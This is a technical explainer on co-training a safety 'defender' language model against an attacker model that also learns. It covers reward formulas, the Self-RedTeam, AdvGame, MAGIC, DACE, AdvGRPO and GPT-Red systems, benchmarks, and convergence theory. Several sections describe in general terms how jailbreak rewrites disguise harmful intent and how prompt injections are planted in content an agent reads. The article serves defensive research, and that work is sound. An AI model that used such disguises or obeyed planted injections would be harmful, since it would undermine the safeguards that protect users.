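# Training stability when the safety reward depends on an attacker that also learns

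## How a defender is trained against an attacker that also learns

Developers do most of a language model's safety training after the model has learned to write. They give it harmful and harmless requests, score its answers, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, is limited here by the requests developers use. A model trained on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safety training) can learn to refuse all of them and still answer a new one, because people who write jailbreaks change the wording once the old wording stops working.

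Adversarial co-training replaces the fixed list of prompts with a second language model, the attacker, which writes new ones. The defender, the model that the developers want to make safe, answers them, and a third model, the judge, scores the exchange. The attacker and defender both learn in the same run, at once or in short turns, so the attacks change as the defender improves. When both roles share a single set of weights, the method is called self-play. Co-training makes training less stable because the defender's score now depends on another network that is still changing.

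The idea of improving one network by training another against it goes back to generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its attacker and defender to this pair, though in a generative adversarial network the opponent also does the scoring, while language-model co-training uses a separate judge. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to red-team another, that is, to attack it to find its faults. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and the target model stayed fixed. Developers usually patched such faults in rounds, according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026).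 They trained an attacker, trained the defender on its prompts, and repeated. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the attacker overfit to an outdated defender, while the defender always trails the newest attacks. Co-training shortens each round to one or a few gradient steps.

### One training step

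Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam is a simple version of this loop. Each step begins with a seed prompt, an undisguised request. The researchers drew 26,000 seeds, half harmful and half benign, from a public collection called WildJailbreak. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart might ask for one that reads public government files.

The attacker reasons privately, in text hidden from the defender, and then rewrites the seed prompt. The rewrite must keep the seed's intent but change how it looks, so that a harmful request is harder to recognise and a harmless one seems suspicious. The harmless requests matter because a defender that saw only harmful prompts could earn the full reward by refusing everything. After receiving the rewritten prompt, the defender reasons privately and answers.

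The judge, a seven-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, then assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A fixed formula turns these labels into points. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses points for a harmful one, with a further term for whether it refused or complied appropriately. The attacker receives the same amounts with the sign reversed. Both roles also get small rewards for keeping to the required format, and the attacker gets another for a rewrite that stays in its seed's class, harmful or benign.

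Suppose a disguised harmful request gets through and the defender complies. The update then makes the defender less likely to give that answer and the attacker more likely to use that kind of disguise. When the same seed comes up again, the attacker favours a disguise that the defender has begun to resist. Liu and colleagues found that generating new attacks during training made self-play take 44 to 48 percent longer than training the defender alone on fixed prompts.

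Models that have already had safety training tend to refuse to write attacks, which makes it hard to start training one as an attacker. In their experiments with Llama, Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from a version of the model with its refusals removed. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, instead gave the attacker supervised training on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues had theirs practise against a frozen model before co-training began.

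### What the defender maximises

Write $\rho$ for the attacker, $\pi$ for the defender, $s$ for the seed prompt, $x$ for the attacker's rewrite and $y$ for the defender's answer. The defender's objective is the judge's expected score:

$$J(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\,s\sim\mathcal{D},\;x\sim\rho(\cdot\mid s),\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(s,x,y)\big]$$

The formula averages a score over many seeds drawn from the data set $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker rewrites each seed, the defender answers the rewritten version, and the result is scored.

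The scoring rule $R$ is usually fixed. The researchers choose a judge before training and leave its weights alone, so the same prompt with the same answer earns the same score on the last day as on the first, apart from any randomness in the judge's own output. What the attacker controls is the distribution of $x$. Let $V_\pi(x)$ be the average score that a given defender earns on prompt $x$. If the attacker moves from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ while the defender stands still, then for any one seed the defender's expected score changes by

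$$\sum_x \big[\rho'(x\mid s)-\rho(x\mid s)\big]\,V_\pi(x).$$

In an invented example, a defender scores an average of 0.9 on blunt requests and −0.2 on disguised ones. Against an attacker that sends 90 percent blunt requests and 10 percent disguised ones, it averages 0.79. If the attacker learns to send 70 percent disguised requests, the average falls to 0.13, even though neither the defender nor the judge has changed.

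Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, limits the attacker's freedom to rewrite a seed prompt. A rewrite that abandons the seed's meaning can never beat one that keeps it. When a rewrite does abandon the meaning, the judge's preference between the defender's answers is random, so the defender learns nothing systematic from it.

### From a score to a change in the weights

Most of these systems use a policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs, and $\theta$ stands for the defender's weights:

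$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=R(s,x,y)-b$$

The defender's update makes answers that score above the baseline $b$ more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the gap, which is called the advantage, $A$. The formula treats the attacker's current prompts as fixed, so the update does not account for how the attacker will react to it.

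Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and grades them on a curve:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer counts as good only if it beats its siblings. With four answers, three of which earn +1 and one −1, the three safe ones get an advantage of about 0.58 each and the unsafe one gets −1.73. If all four earn the same reward there is nothing to learn from the prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case. GRPO then maximises

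$$\min\big(w_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over the group, where $w_i$ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 on the strength of one batch.

The attacker's update has the same form but uses different inputs. In MAGIC, the attacker writes a group of rewrites of one seed, the defender answers each once, and the rewrites are compared with one another. A single answer is a noisy test because a rewrite that would usually succeed can look weak if the defender happens to refuse it that time.

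Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that takes its baseline from the whole batch of exchanges instead of from answers to one prompt. Liu and colleagues average attacker turns and defender turns separately, which they found critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards.

A KL penalty restrains the update further. It charges the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training:

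$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. The defender therefore benefits from departing from its earlier behavior only when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Paulus and colleagues apply the same penalty to the attacker, which keeps its prompts close to human-readable text.

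AdvGame drops numerical scores altogether. Paulus and colleagues hold that a language model is a poor marker of single answers and a better judge of which of two is preferable, so they use online DPO (direct preference optimization). The defender writes two answers to the same prompt, and the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Let $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ measure how strongly the defender favours the winner, and let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference copy. The defender minimises

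$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})}\big).$$

This quantity, called the logistic loss, falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against the reference copy, so the KL penalty is already inside the formula. "Online" means that the answers are fresh samples from models in the current run, and not entries in an old data set. In each AdvGame step the attacker writes two rewrites of a seed and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each rewrite and then compares the two rewrites by those better answers. The attacker therefore has to beat the defender on the better of its two tries.

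### Five systems compared

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC are both close to zero-sum, apart from their additional rewards. Paulus and colleagues think a zero-sum game is the wrong choice. An attacker rewarded simply for the defender's failures can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal, and a defender trained this way learns little about real attacks. They instead reward the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

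*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds to MAGIC a bonus for types of attack that the attacker has rarely used and a store of old successful attacks that the defender keeps facing. AdvGRPO, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, splits the reward into channels. The attacker is scored separately on the harm it elicits and the quality of its prompt, while the defender is scored on resisting attacks and, for benign requests, on being helpful. The system normalises each channel before adding them up, so that channels with large variations do not outweigh those with small ones.

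| System | Source | Models | Update rule and order | Payoffs | Judge in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | One, in both roles | REINFORCE++, both roles together | Nearly zero-sum | WildGuard labels |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | Two | Online DPO, both models in every step | Non-zero-sum | Language model comparing pairs |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | Two | GRPO in turns, defender first | Zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker | Qwen3Guard labels |
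| DACE | Yu and colleagues | Two | GRPO in turns, attacker first | As MAGIC, plus a bonus for rarely used attacks | Qwen3Guard labels |
| AdvGRPO | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two | GRPO in turns of several steps | Opposed on harm, with separate channels for other qualities | GPT-4.1 scores from 0 to 1 |

The defenders in these experiments are small by current standards, mostly open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

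### What the benchmarks measure

Five test sets recur in the results. Most of the numbers are attack success rates, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. A few are benign compliance rates, the share of harmless prompts that the model answers.

- HarmBench measures how often requests for a standard set of harmful behaviours succeed, with a purpose-built classifier as judge.
- WildJailbreak measures how often disguised harmful prompts succeed, and, in a separate part, how often the model answers harmless prompts that look like attacks.
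- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", measures resistance to hand-written role-play jailbreaks.
- WildGuardTest measures how often harmful prompts succeed, both in plain wording and in adversarial wording.
- XSTest measures whether the model answers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and whether it still refuses the harmful ones.

A model's measured safety depends heavily on the test. Liu and colleagues found that, before any co-training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 2.7 percent of WildGuardTest's plain harmful prompts, 30.3 percent of its adversarial ones, and 86.4 percent of the adversarial ones in WildJailbreak. It also answered 94.8 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, so co-training could raise that rate only slightly but could lower it a lot. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE all take their training seeds from the WildJailbreak collection, so an improvement on WildJailbreak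 is weaker evidence of safety against unfamiliar attacks than an equal improvement on DAN or HarmBench.

### What frontier laboratories have disclosed

AdvGame came out of Meta and AdvGRPO out of Microsoft, both as research on open models. For models that the public uses, OpenAI has published the most, and the method it describes combines continuous learning with rounds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In each iteration, the system picks a task, a defender and a place for the planted text. The attacker uses a software tool to test drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. Automatic checks give the attacker a score of zero if it has broken the rules, for instance by editing something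 that a real outsider could not change. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. Both models learn from the outcome, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and for finishing the task.

OpenAI calls this self-play, although the attacker and defenders are separate models. The attacker faces a population of defenders drawn from past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. Training the attacker used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

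According to OpenAI's 15 July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished its own training before it generated attacks for training the production model, GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had been used in the same way for earlier releases, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper and since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Attacker and defenders therefore adapt to each other continuously within the GPT-Red run, while the released models improve in rounds, with one attacker per generation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure measures resistance to the fixed attacker whose output GPT-5.6 trained on, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

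OpenAI earlier used a similar cycle for its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company continuously trains updated agents against its best automated attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. In its example, the attacker found a new class of injections, and OpenAI then retrained the agent and released the new version to all users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions new robustness training techniques without describing them. It also says that OpenAI checked the result with new rounds of automated red teaming, using its latest internal attackers.

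Other laboratories have disclosed less about the attacker's side of training. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an automated system that constantly attacks its Gemini models to uncover weaknesses. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said that it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for resisting prompt injections planted in simulated web content, but it did not say whether a learning attacker writes them. The same announcement describes an adaptive attacker but presents it as a test. This attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment and combines techniques already known to work. It succeeded in 8.0 percent of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4 percent with Anthropic's improved safeguards added.

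## Why the defender's reward keeps moving

During co-training, developers usually watch one number, the defender's average score on the latest batch of attacks. Between two readings both models have changed, so a rise or fall mixes what the defender has learned with how the attacker has responded. A little algebra separates the two. Let $\pi_t$ and $\rho_t$ be the defender and attacker at step $t$, and $J$ the defender's expected score:

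$$J(\pi_{t+1},\rho_{t+1})-J(\pi_t,\rho_t)=\underbrace{J(\pi_{t+1},\rho_t)-J(\pi_t,\rho_t)}_{\text{gain}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{t+1},\rho_{t+1})-J(\pi_{t+1},\rho_t)}_{\text{shift}}$$

The gain is the change in the defender's score from its own update, measured against the attacker it trained on. The shift is the change in the new defender's score when the attacker then updates. Computing either requires the new defender's score against the old attacker, which a log of current scores doesn't include.

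In a hypothetical run, the score is the share of attacks that the defender answers safely. The defender starts at 0.60, and after its update it scores 0.75 against the same attacker. The attacker then adapts, and the next logged score is 0.62. The logged score rises by only 0.02 because the attacker's adaptation cancels 0.13 of the defender's 0.15 gain. With a batch of 256 attacks, the standard error of each score is about 0.03, so a developer could not be sure that the defender's score had risen at all.

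The size of the shift shows the least the attacker can have changed. When scores run from 0 to 1, the shift cannot exceed the share of the attacker's probability that has moved from some prompts to others, so a fall of 0.13 means that at least 13 percent has moved.

Whether the gain holds against the new attacker depends on a fourth score, that of the old defender against the new attacker. If it is 0.45, the defender's update also raised the score against the new attacks by 0.17. If it is 0.62, the update made no difference against them, and if it is 0.70, the update lowered the score. The logged curve is identical in all three cases. Plotting the attacker's reward beside it adds little, because in a zero-sum game that is the same curve upside down.

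### Fixed rules and a learning opponent

Scores also change during ordinary reinforcement learning, and the learner often meets situations it has never seen. A robot that learns to open doors will find new rooms behind them, but the doors keep working the same way. The standard model of such problems, the Markov decision process, assumes that taking a given action in a given state always has the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities and rewards, throughout training.

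*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that a second learner breaks the assumption that the environment is stationary. The value of a state depends on both policies, and the best policy is the one that responds best to the opponent's current policy. If the opponent stops learning, the environment becomes stationary again, even if the opponent still picks its moves at random.

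AdvGRPO trains its two models in alternating turns of ten steps, freezing one while the other learns, so the defender faces a fixed attacker during each of its turns. Any lasting rise in the defender's safety score within a turn is gain, and the change in score between the end of one defender turn and the start of the next is shift. A developer who marks these boundaries on the plot can separate the two, apart from sampling noise, with almost no extra work. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame update both roles together, so their training has no such boundaries.

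In principle, one could restore fixed rules by treating the attacker's weights as part of the state, since the attacker's learning algorithm does not change. But the state would then include billions of numbers that the defender cannot see, and it would never repeat.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank methods for handling a changing opponent by sophistication. The simplest methods ignore the change, and the next simplest forget old data and adapt to recent data. Others prepare for an assumed kind of opponent or learn a model of the actual one, and the most sophisticated also account for the opponent's reasoning about the learner. Most language-model co-training belongs with the forgetting methods, since each update relies mainly on fresh attacks.

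### Anticipating the attacker's next step

A more ambitious approach puts the opponent's learning into the update itself. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent a naive learner if it improves its score as though the opponent were standing still. Their method, LOLA, instead improves the score that the agent will have after the opponent's next update. With $\theta$ for the defender's weights, $\varphi$ for the attacker's and $\Delta\varphi$ for the attacker's next step, the quantity to maximise is

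$$J(\theta,\varphi+\Delta\varphi)\approx J(\theta,\varphi)+\Delta\varphi^{\top}\nabla_\varphi J(\theta,\varphi)$$

The last term estimates the shift. In a zero-sum game the attacker performs gradient descent on the defender's score, so $\Delta\varphi=-\eta\nabla_\varphi J$ for a step size $\eta$, and the estimate becomes $-\eta\lVert\nabla_\varphi J\rVert^2$. A defender trained this way gives up some current score so that small changes in the attacks do little to lower its score, which is close to what people mean by robustness.

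Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on small games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea by deriving a gradient with three parts: the usual one for the current policy, one for the agent's own future learning, and one for its influence on the other agents' future learning.

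LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later fixes, including one that combines LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule.

All five co-training systems described earlier train naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' sense. The obstacle to using LOLA is probably the compute needed for second derivatives that run through both models, rather than access, since the developers own both sets of weights.

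### What the shift does to the update

In many reinforcement-learning systems, a second network, called a critic, learns to predict the score, and its prediction serves as the policy gradient's baseline. A critic trained on last week's attacks predicts badly on this week's. In the invented example above, a baseline still at 0.75 when the true average is 0.62 makes every advantage 0.13 too low. This does not bias the plain policy gradient on average, because the error is the same for good and bad answers. It does add a little noise in this case, raising the mean squared advantage by about 7 percent.

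The updates are noisiest on new kinds of attack, which are the ones the defender most needs to learn from. For example, if the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 for a disguised prompt on which the defender averages 0.1, the mean squared advantage on that prompt is about eight times what it would be with a correct baseline.

A critic can still work at large scale. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used one to train teams of simulated agents at hide-and-seek, and gave it information about the whole playing field, including what the players couldn't see. Each batch contained 64,000 short stretches of play. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged, perhaps in part because small batches average away less of the noise. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO have no critic, and their baselines carry nothing over from an earlier attacker.

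Stored samples also go out of date. The ratio $w_i$ in GRPO's formula corrects for changes in the defender since it wrote an answer, but not for changes in the attacker. Reusing an old exchange properly would also require multiplying by $\rho'(x\mid s)/\rho(x\mid s)$, which measures how much more likely the new attacker is than the old one to write that prompt. If the attacker moves from 10 percent disguised requests to 70 percent, as in the earlier example, then among 100 stored prompts the 10 disguised ones each get a weight of 7 and the 90 blunt ones a weight of one third. With such uneven weights, the stored prompts carry about as much information as 20 fresh ones, and they still lack any disguise that the old attacker never wrote.

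For this reason, most co-training methods use recently generated data. Liu and colleagues update on each exchange as soon as the models produce it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues take only two gradient steps on each batch before collecting another.

Stored prompts stay useful for training longer than stored answers because the current defender can answer them again. DACE replays old attacks this way, so only the choice of prompts is old. The defender then trains against a mix of past and present attackers, which deliberately changes the objective. Yu and colleagues credit GRPO's per-prompt normalisation with keeping these mixed updates stable even though the old and new attacks differ in difficulty.

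The earlier example of four answers, three of them safe, was an easy prompt. On a hard prompt with only one safe answer among the four, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each unsafe answer gets −0.58. The average reward drops from 0.5 to −0.5, but the advantages still favor the safe answer and sum to zero. A baseline computed over the whole batch would penalize most answers to the hard prompt simply because the prompt was hard.

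No baseline can correct for the attacker's choice of prompts. The defender's gradient is an average over those prompts, weighted by how often each kind appears. If the attacker stops producing role-play attacks, the defender gets no more training on them, however carefully the system grades its other answers. The advantages would not reveal this change, because they sum to zero within each group both before and after it.

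AdvGRPO's group baseline removes less of the variation in prompt difficulty than standard GRPO's does. In single-turn training, Bullwinkel and colleagues run the whole attack eight times for each seed, so each of the eight answers responds to a different rewrite. An answer can score higher than the others in its group because it was better or because its prompt was easier. The baseline corrects for the seed's difficulty, but differences between rewrites remain in the advantages as noise.

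### Why the curve is ambiguous

Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents are an unusually visible example of learning that the reward measures poorly. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games after that, the hiders were locking the ramps away. The seekers eventually learned to ride on top of a box to reach the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box in advance.

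This last defence was an advance, but the hiders' reward kept falling after they found it, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from reward alone whether both sides are improving evenly or have stopped improving. They tracked learning with other measures, such as how far the boxes moved and how many the agents locked.

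A flat reward curve doesn't prove that the players have found a good solution. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. At the game's Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and average a reward of zero. Two players who always choose rock also average zero, but either would lose to an opponent who chose paper.

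A defender can earn a high reward in training and still do poorly against other attacks. Liu and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play. The first defender's reward was soon nearly perfect, while the self-play defender's started low and climbed slowly. But on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, the 14-billion-parameter version trained on fixed attacks gave harmful answers 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the self-play version. When both also received supervised training on ordinary conversations, the gap narrowed to 50.5 versus 37.2 percent. Because the fixed attacks didn't change during training, the first defender's reward curve accurately measured its improvement, but only against those attacks.

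Baker and colleagues regard Elo ratings, the chess system that summarizes each player's results in one number, as more reliable than reward. Elo works well when the better player usually beats the worse one. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a case where this condition did not hold among teams trained to play simulated football. Team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its games against B, B did so in 71.1 percent of its games against C, and C did so in 65.3 percent of its games against A. Elo ranked B first in the tournament and A fifth, and implied that B would beat A 62 percent of the time.

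### Cross-play tables

To tell progress from cycling, the developer has to hold one side fixed while varying the other. Researchers who evolved competing robots and programs were doing this by the 1990s, and the method applies directly here. The developer saves both models at intervals, then tests every saved defender against every saved attacker, using the same seeds and the same judge. For single-turn attacks this takes fairly little compute, because each attacker has to write its prompts only once. With five checkpoints per model and 400 seeds, the test requires 2,000 prompts and 10,000 answers. Attackers that converse over several turns need a new conversation for every pairing.

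The three tables below use invented numbers. Each entry is the share of attacks that a defender answers safely. D1 to D3 are defenders saved early, midway and late in a run, and A1 to A3 are the attackers saved at the same points. The training log would show the diagonal, where each defender faces the attacker saved at the same point. Every diagonal entry is 0.60 in all three tables.

Both sides improve (invented numbers):

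| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| D3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Scores rise down every column because later defenders do better against any given attacker, and they fall along every row because later attackers do better against any given defender. DACE's measured table has this general shape, and the scores on its diagonal change little while both sides improve.

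Neither side improves (invented numbers):

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| D2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

It makes no difference here which checkpoint meets which. The models may still be changing, but not in ways that affect the result.

The two sides chase each other in a circle (invented numbers):

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
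| D2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each defender performs very well against the previous attacker but very poorly against the next. D3 does very well against A2 but has lost D2's ability to defend against A1, and every row has the same average. If the pattern continued, a fourth pair of checkpoints would behave like the first. Game theory gives reasons to expect such cycles in some kinds of training.

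A reward curve that rises and falls is just as hard to interpret. If the developer saved the models at uneven points in their turns, the diagonal of the first table might go up and down even while both sides steadily improved. The columns would still show the defender's improvement, because the attacker is the same throughout each column.

The developer also needs a second table for benign seeds, since blanket refusal would fill the first with perfect scores.

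The table also includes only opponents from the run itself. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against new ones). A cross-play table measures the first two. The competitive evolution experiments they review had not produced long-term global progress, and most often the agents cycled, dropping and rediscovering similar strategies. If an attacker has only ever used one family of disguises, a defender can improve against every attacker in the table and remain vulnerable to all others.

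When the defender's reward keeps moving, it helps to bring in opponents from outside its own training run. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), the researchers trained agents in eight separate runs and, at regular intervals, played each run's agents against opponents from all eight. A safety team could do the same with attackers from several runs and add attacks written by people.

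### AdvGRPO's training curves

Bullwinkel and colleagues publish curves for a run that pitted a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a 7-billion-parameter defender. The attacker had already trained against a frozen model, so at first it earned high rewards while the defender did poorly. The defender's safety score then rose and the attacker's reward fell. Both rewards fluctuated as the models adapted to each other, then settled after about 500 steps. The defender's helpfulness on benign requests stayed high throughout.

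The defender learned something general, since attack success on outside tests fell from 85.9 to 21.2 percent on WildJailbreak and from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench. The plateau in rewards is harder to interpret because co-training runs lasted at most 500 steps, so the rewards settled just as training stopped, and the main results come from a single random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the plateau to mean that neither model is improving any further. They pick the defender from the start of the plateau because they think more training would only fit it to a narrow set of attacks. They may be right, but all three of the invented tables above would produce the same plateau.

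One comparison in their results suggests stagnation. In a separate experiment, they ran the full recipe three times and stopped at 300 steps. Attack success averaged 21.8 percent on WildJailbreak and 4.9 percent on HarmBench, almost the same as in the longer run. If the attacker was the same size in both experiments, as the scores suggest, training beyond step 300 barely changed the benchmark scores. The attacker and defender could still have been improving against each other during those later steps, and cross-play between checkpoints from steps 300, 400 and 500 would show whether they were.

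## Whether gradient training of two opponents settles

Two models trained against each other can cycle without ever settling, even when each follows its own gradient and improves against its current opponent. Whether they settle depends on the payoffs, the update rule and the starting point. Game theorists have learned a good deal about all three, but mostly in games far smaller than those between language models.

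In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero. If they add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum and behaves the same way, because adding a constant to a payoff doesn't change either player's best choice. A game without this restriction, such as AdvGame, is general-sum. Convergence theorems are much stronger for zero-sum games than for general-sum games.

### The smallest game that fails to settle

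Let one player choose a number $x$ and the other a number $y$, and let the first pay the second $f(x,y)=xy$. The first player wants $f$ small and the second wants it large. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where neither can gain by moving alone. The gradient is $y$ for the first player and $x$ for the second, so simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ give

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

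$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The cross terms cancel, so the distance grows at every step. With steps of size 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, and after 100 steps it has grown about 1.64-fold. The players spiral outward, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players orbit at a constant distance.

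If the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position, the distance stays bounded but the circling continues. A turn of ten steps of size 0.1 has the same effect as one step of size 1, since the gradient doesn't change while the opponent stands still. With turns of that length, the players return to their exact starting point after six rounds. With more than twenty such steps per turn, the distance grows without bound.

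### What a pull toward a reference point does

Now let each player also pay for its distance from zero, with strength $\tau$:

$$x'=x-\eta(y+\tau x),\qquad y'=y+\eta(x-\tau y).$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. If $\eta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1, that factor is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance has shrunk to about 0.61 of its starting value. The distance shrinks only if the steps are small enough. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the limit on $\eta$ is just under 0.2, and at $\eta = 0.2$ the distance grows, though very slowly.

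A KL penalty is a pull of this kind toward the reference model's behaviour. The toy version makes the penalty look better than it is, because the reference point happens to be the equilibrium, which no developer knows in advance. If the reference is at $(1,0)$ instead, the players settle at about $(0.01, 0.10)$ with a pull of strength 0.1, and at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with a pull of strength 1. In general, a stronger pull damps the circling faster and allows larger steps, but the players end up nearer to the reference and further from the original game's equilibrium.

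*GARIP* (2026) measures this trade-off in small games. In games that can be written as a payoff table, plain gradient self-play spiralled outward. Magnetic mirror descent, which pulls toward a fixed reference, stopped at the equilibrium of the penalised game. The paper's own method, in which the reference follows a running average, came close to the equilibrium of the original game.

The same comparison on Kuhn poker, a three-card toy version of the game, measured exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by switching to a best response. Exploitability was 0.076 with the moving reference and 0.54 with the fixed one. R-NaD, an earlier method that also updates its reference, reached 0.30 with default settings, although in the table games it caught up after tuning. Fictitious play, in which each side plays a best response to the other's average past behaviour, had the lowest exploitability,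 at 0.043.

### Averages, last iterates and looking ahead

Convergence theorems concern either the average of all the policies a player used during training (an average-iterate guarantee) or the final policy, which a developer would normally release (a last-iterate guarantee).

In the $xy$ game without a pull, the average of the points approaches the equilibrium even though the last point does not. After 100 steps of size 0.1 from $(1,0)$, the last point is 1.64 from the equilibrium, but the average is only 0.26 away, because the path circles the equilibrium and points on opposite sides partly cancel. More generally, after $T$ steps of size $1/\sqrt{T}$ from the same start, the last point is about 1.65 from the equilibrium, while the average is at most $2.65/\sqrt{T}$ away. With 10,000 steps, the average is therefore within 0.03 of the equilibrium, but the last point is still about 1.65 away.

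An average policy is awkward to use with a language model because a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' weights leaves only one model to store, but it produces a different policy, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by training no weights. Its algorithm samples a list of candidate answers to one prompt, runs the game over that list, and returns the average policy, which is one probability per candidate.

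The extragradient method also stops the spiral, by looking ahead. It takes a provisional step for both players, computes the gradients at the resulting point, and then applies those gradients from the original position. In the $xy$ game this multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which at $\eta=0.1$ is 0.9901, the same factor that the pull produced. The target is still the original equilibrium, so the method introduces no bias, but every step needs two gradient computations.

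Optimistic methods avoid the second computation by reusing the previous gradient. Each step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the $xy$ game, they shrink the distance almost as fast as extragradient does. Paulus and colleagues cite such methods as the inspiration for AdvGame's rule of comparing the attacker's rewrites by the defender's better answers. Under this rule, the attacker trains against a defender slightly better than the current one, which roughly substitutes for looking one step ahead.

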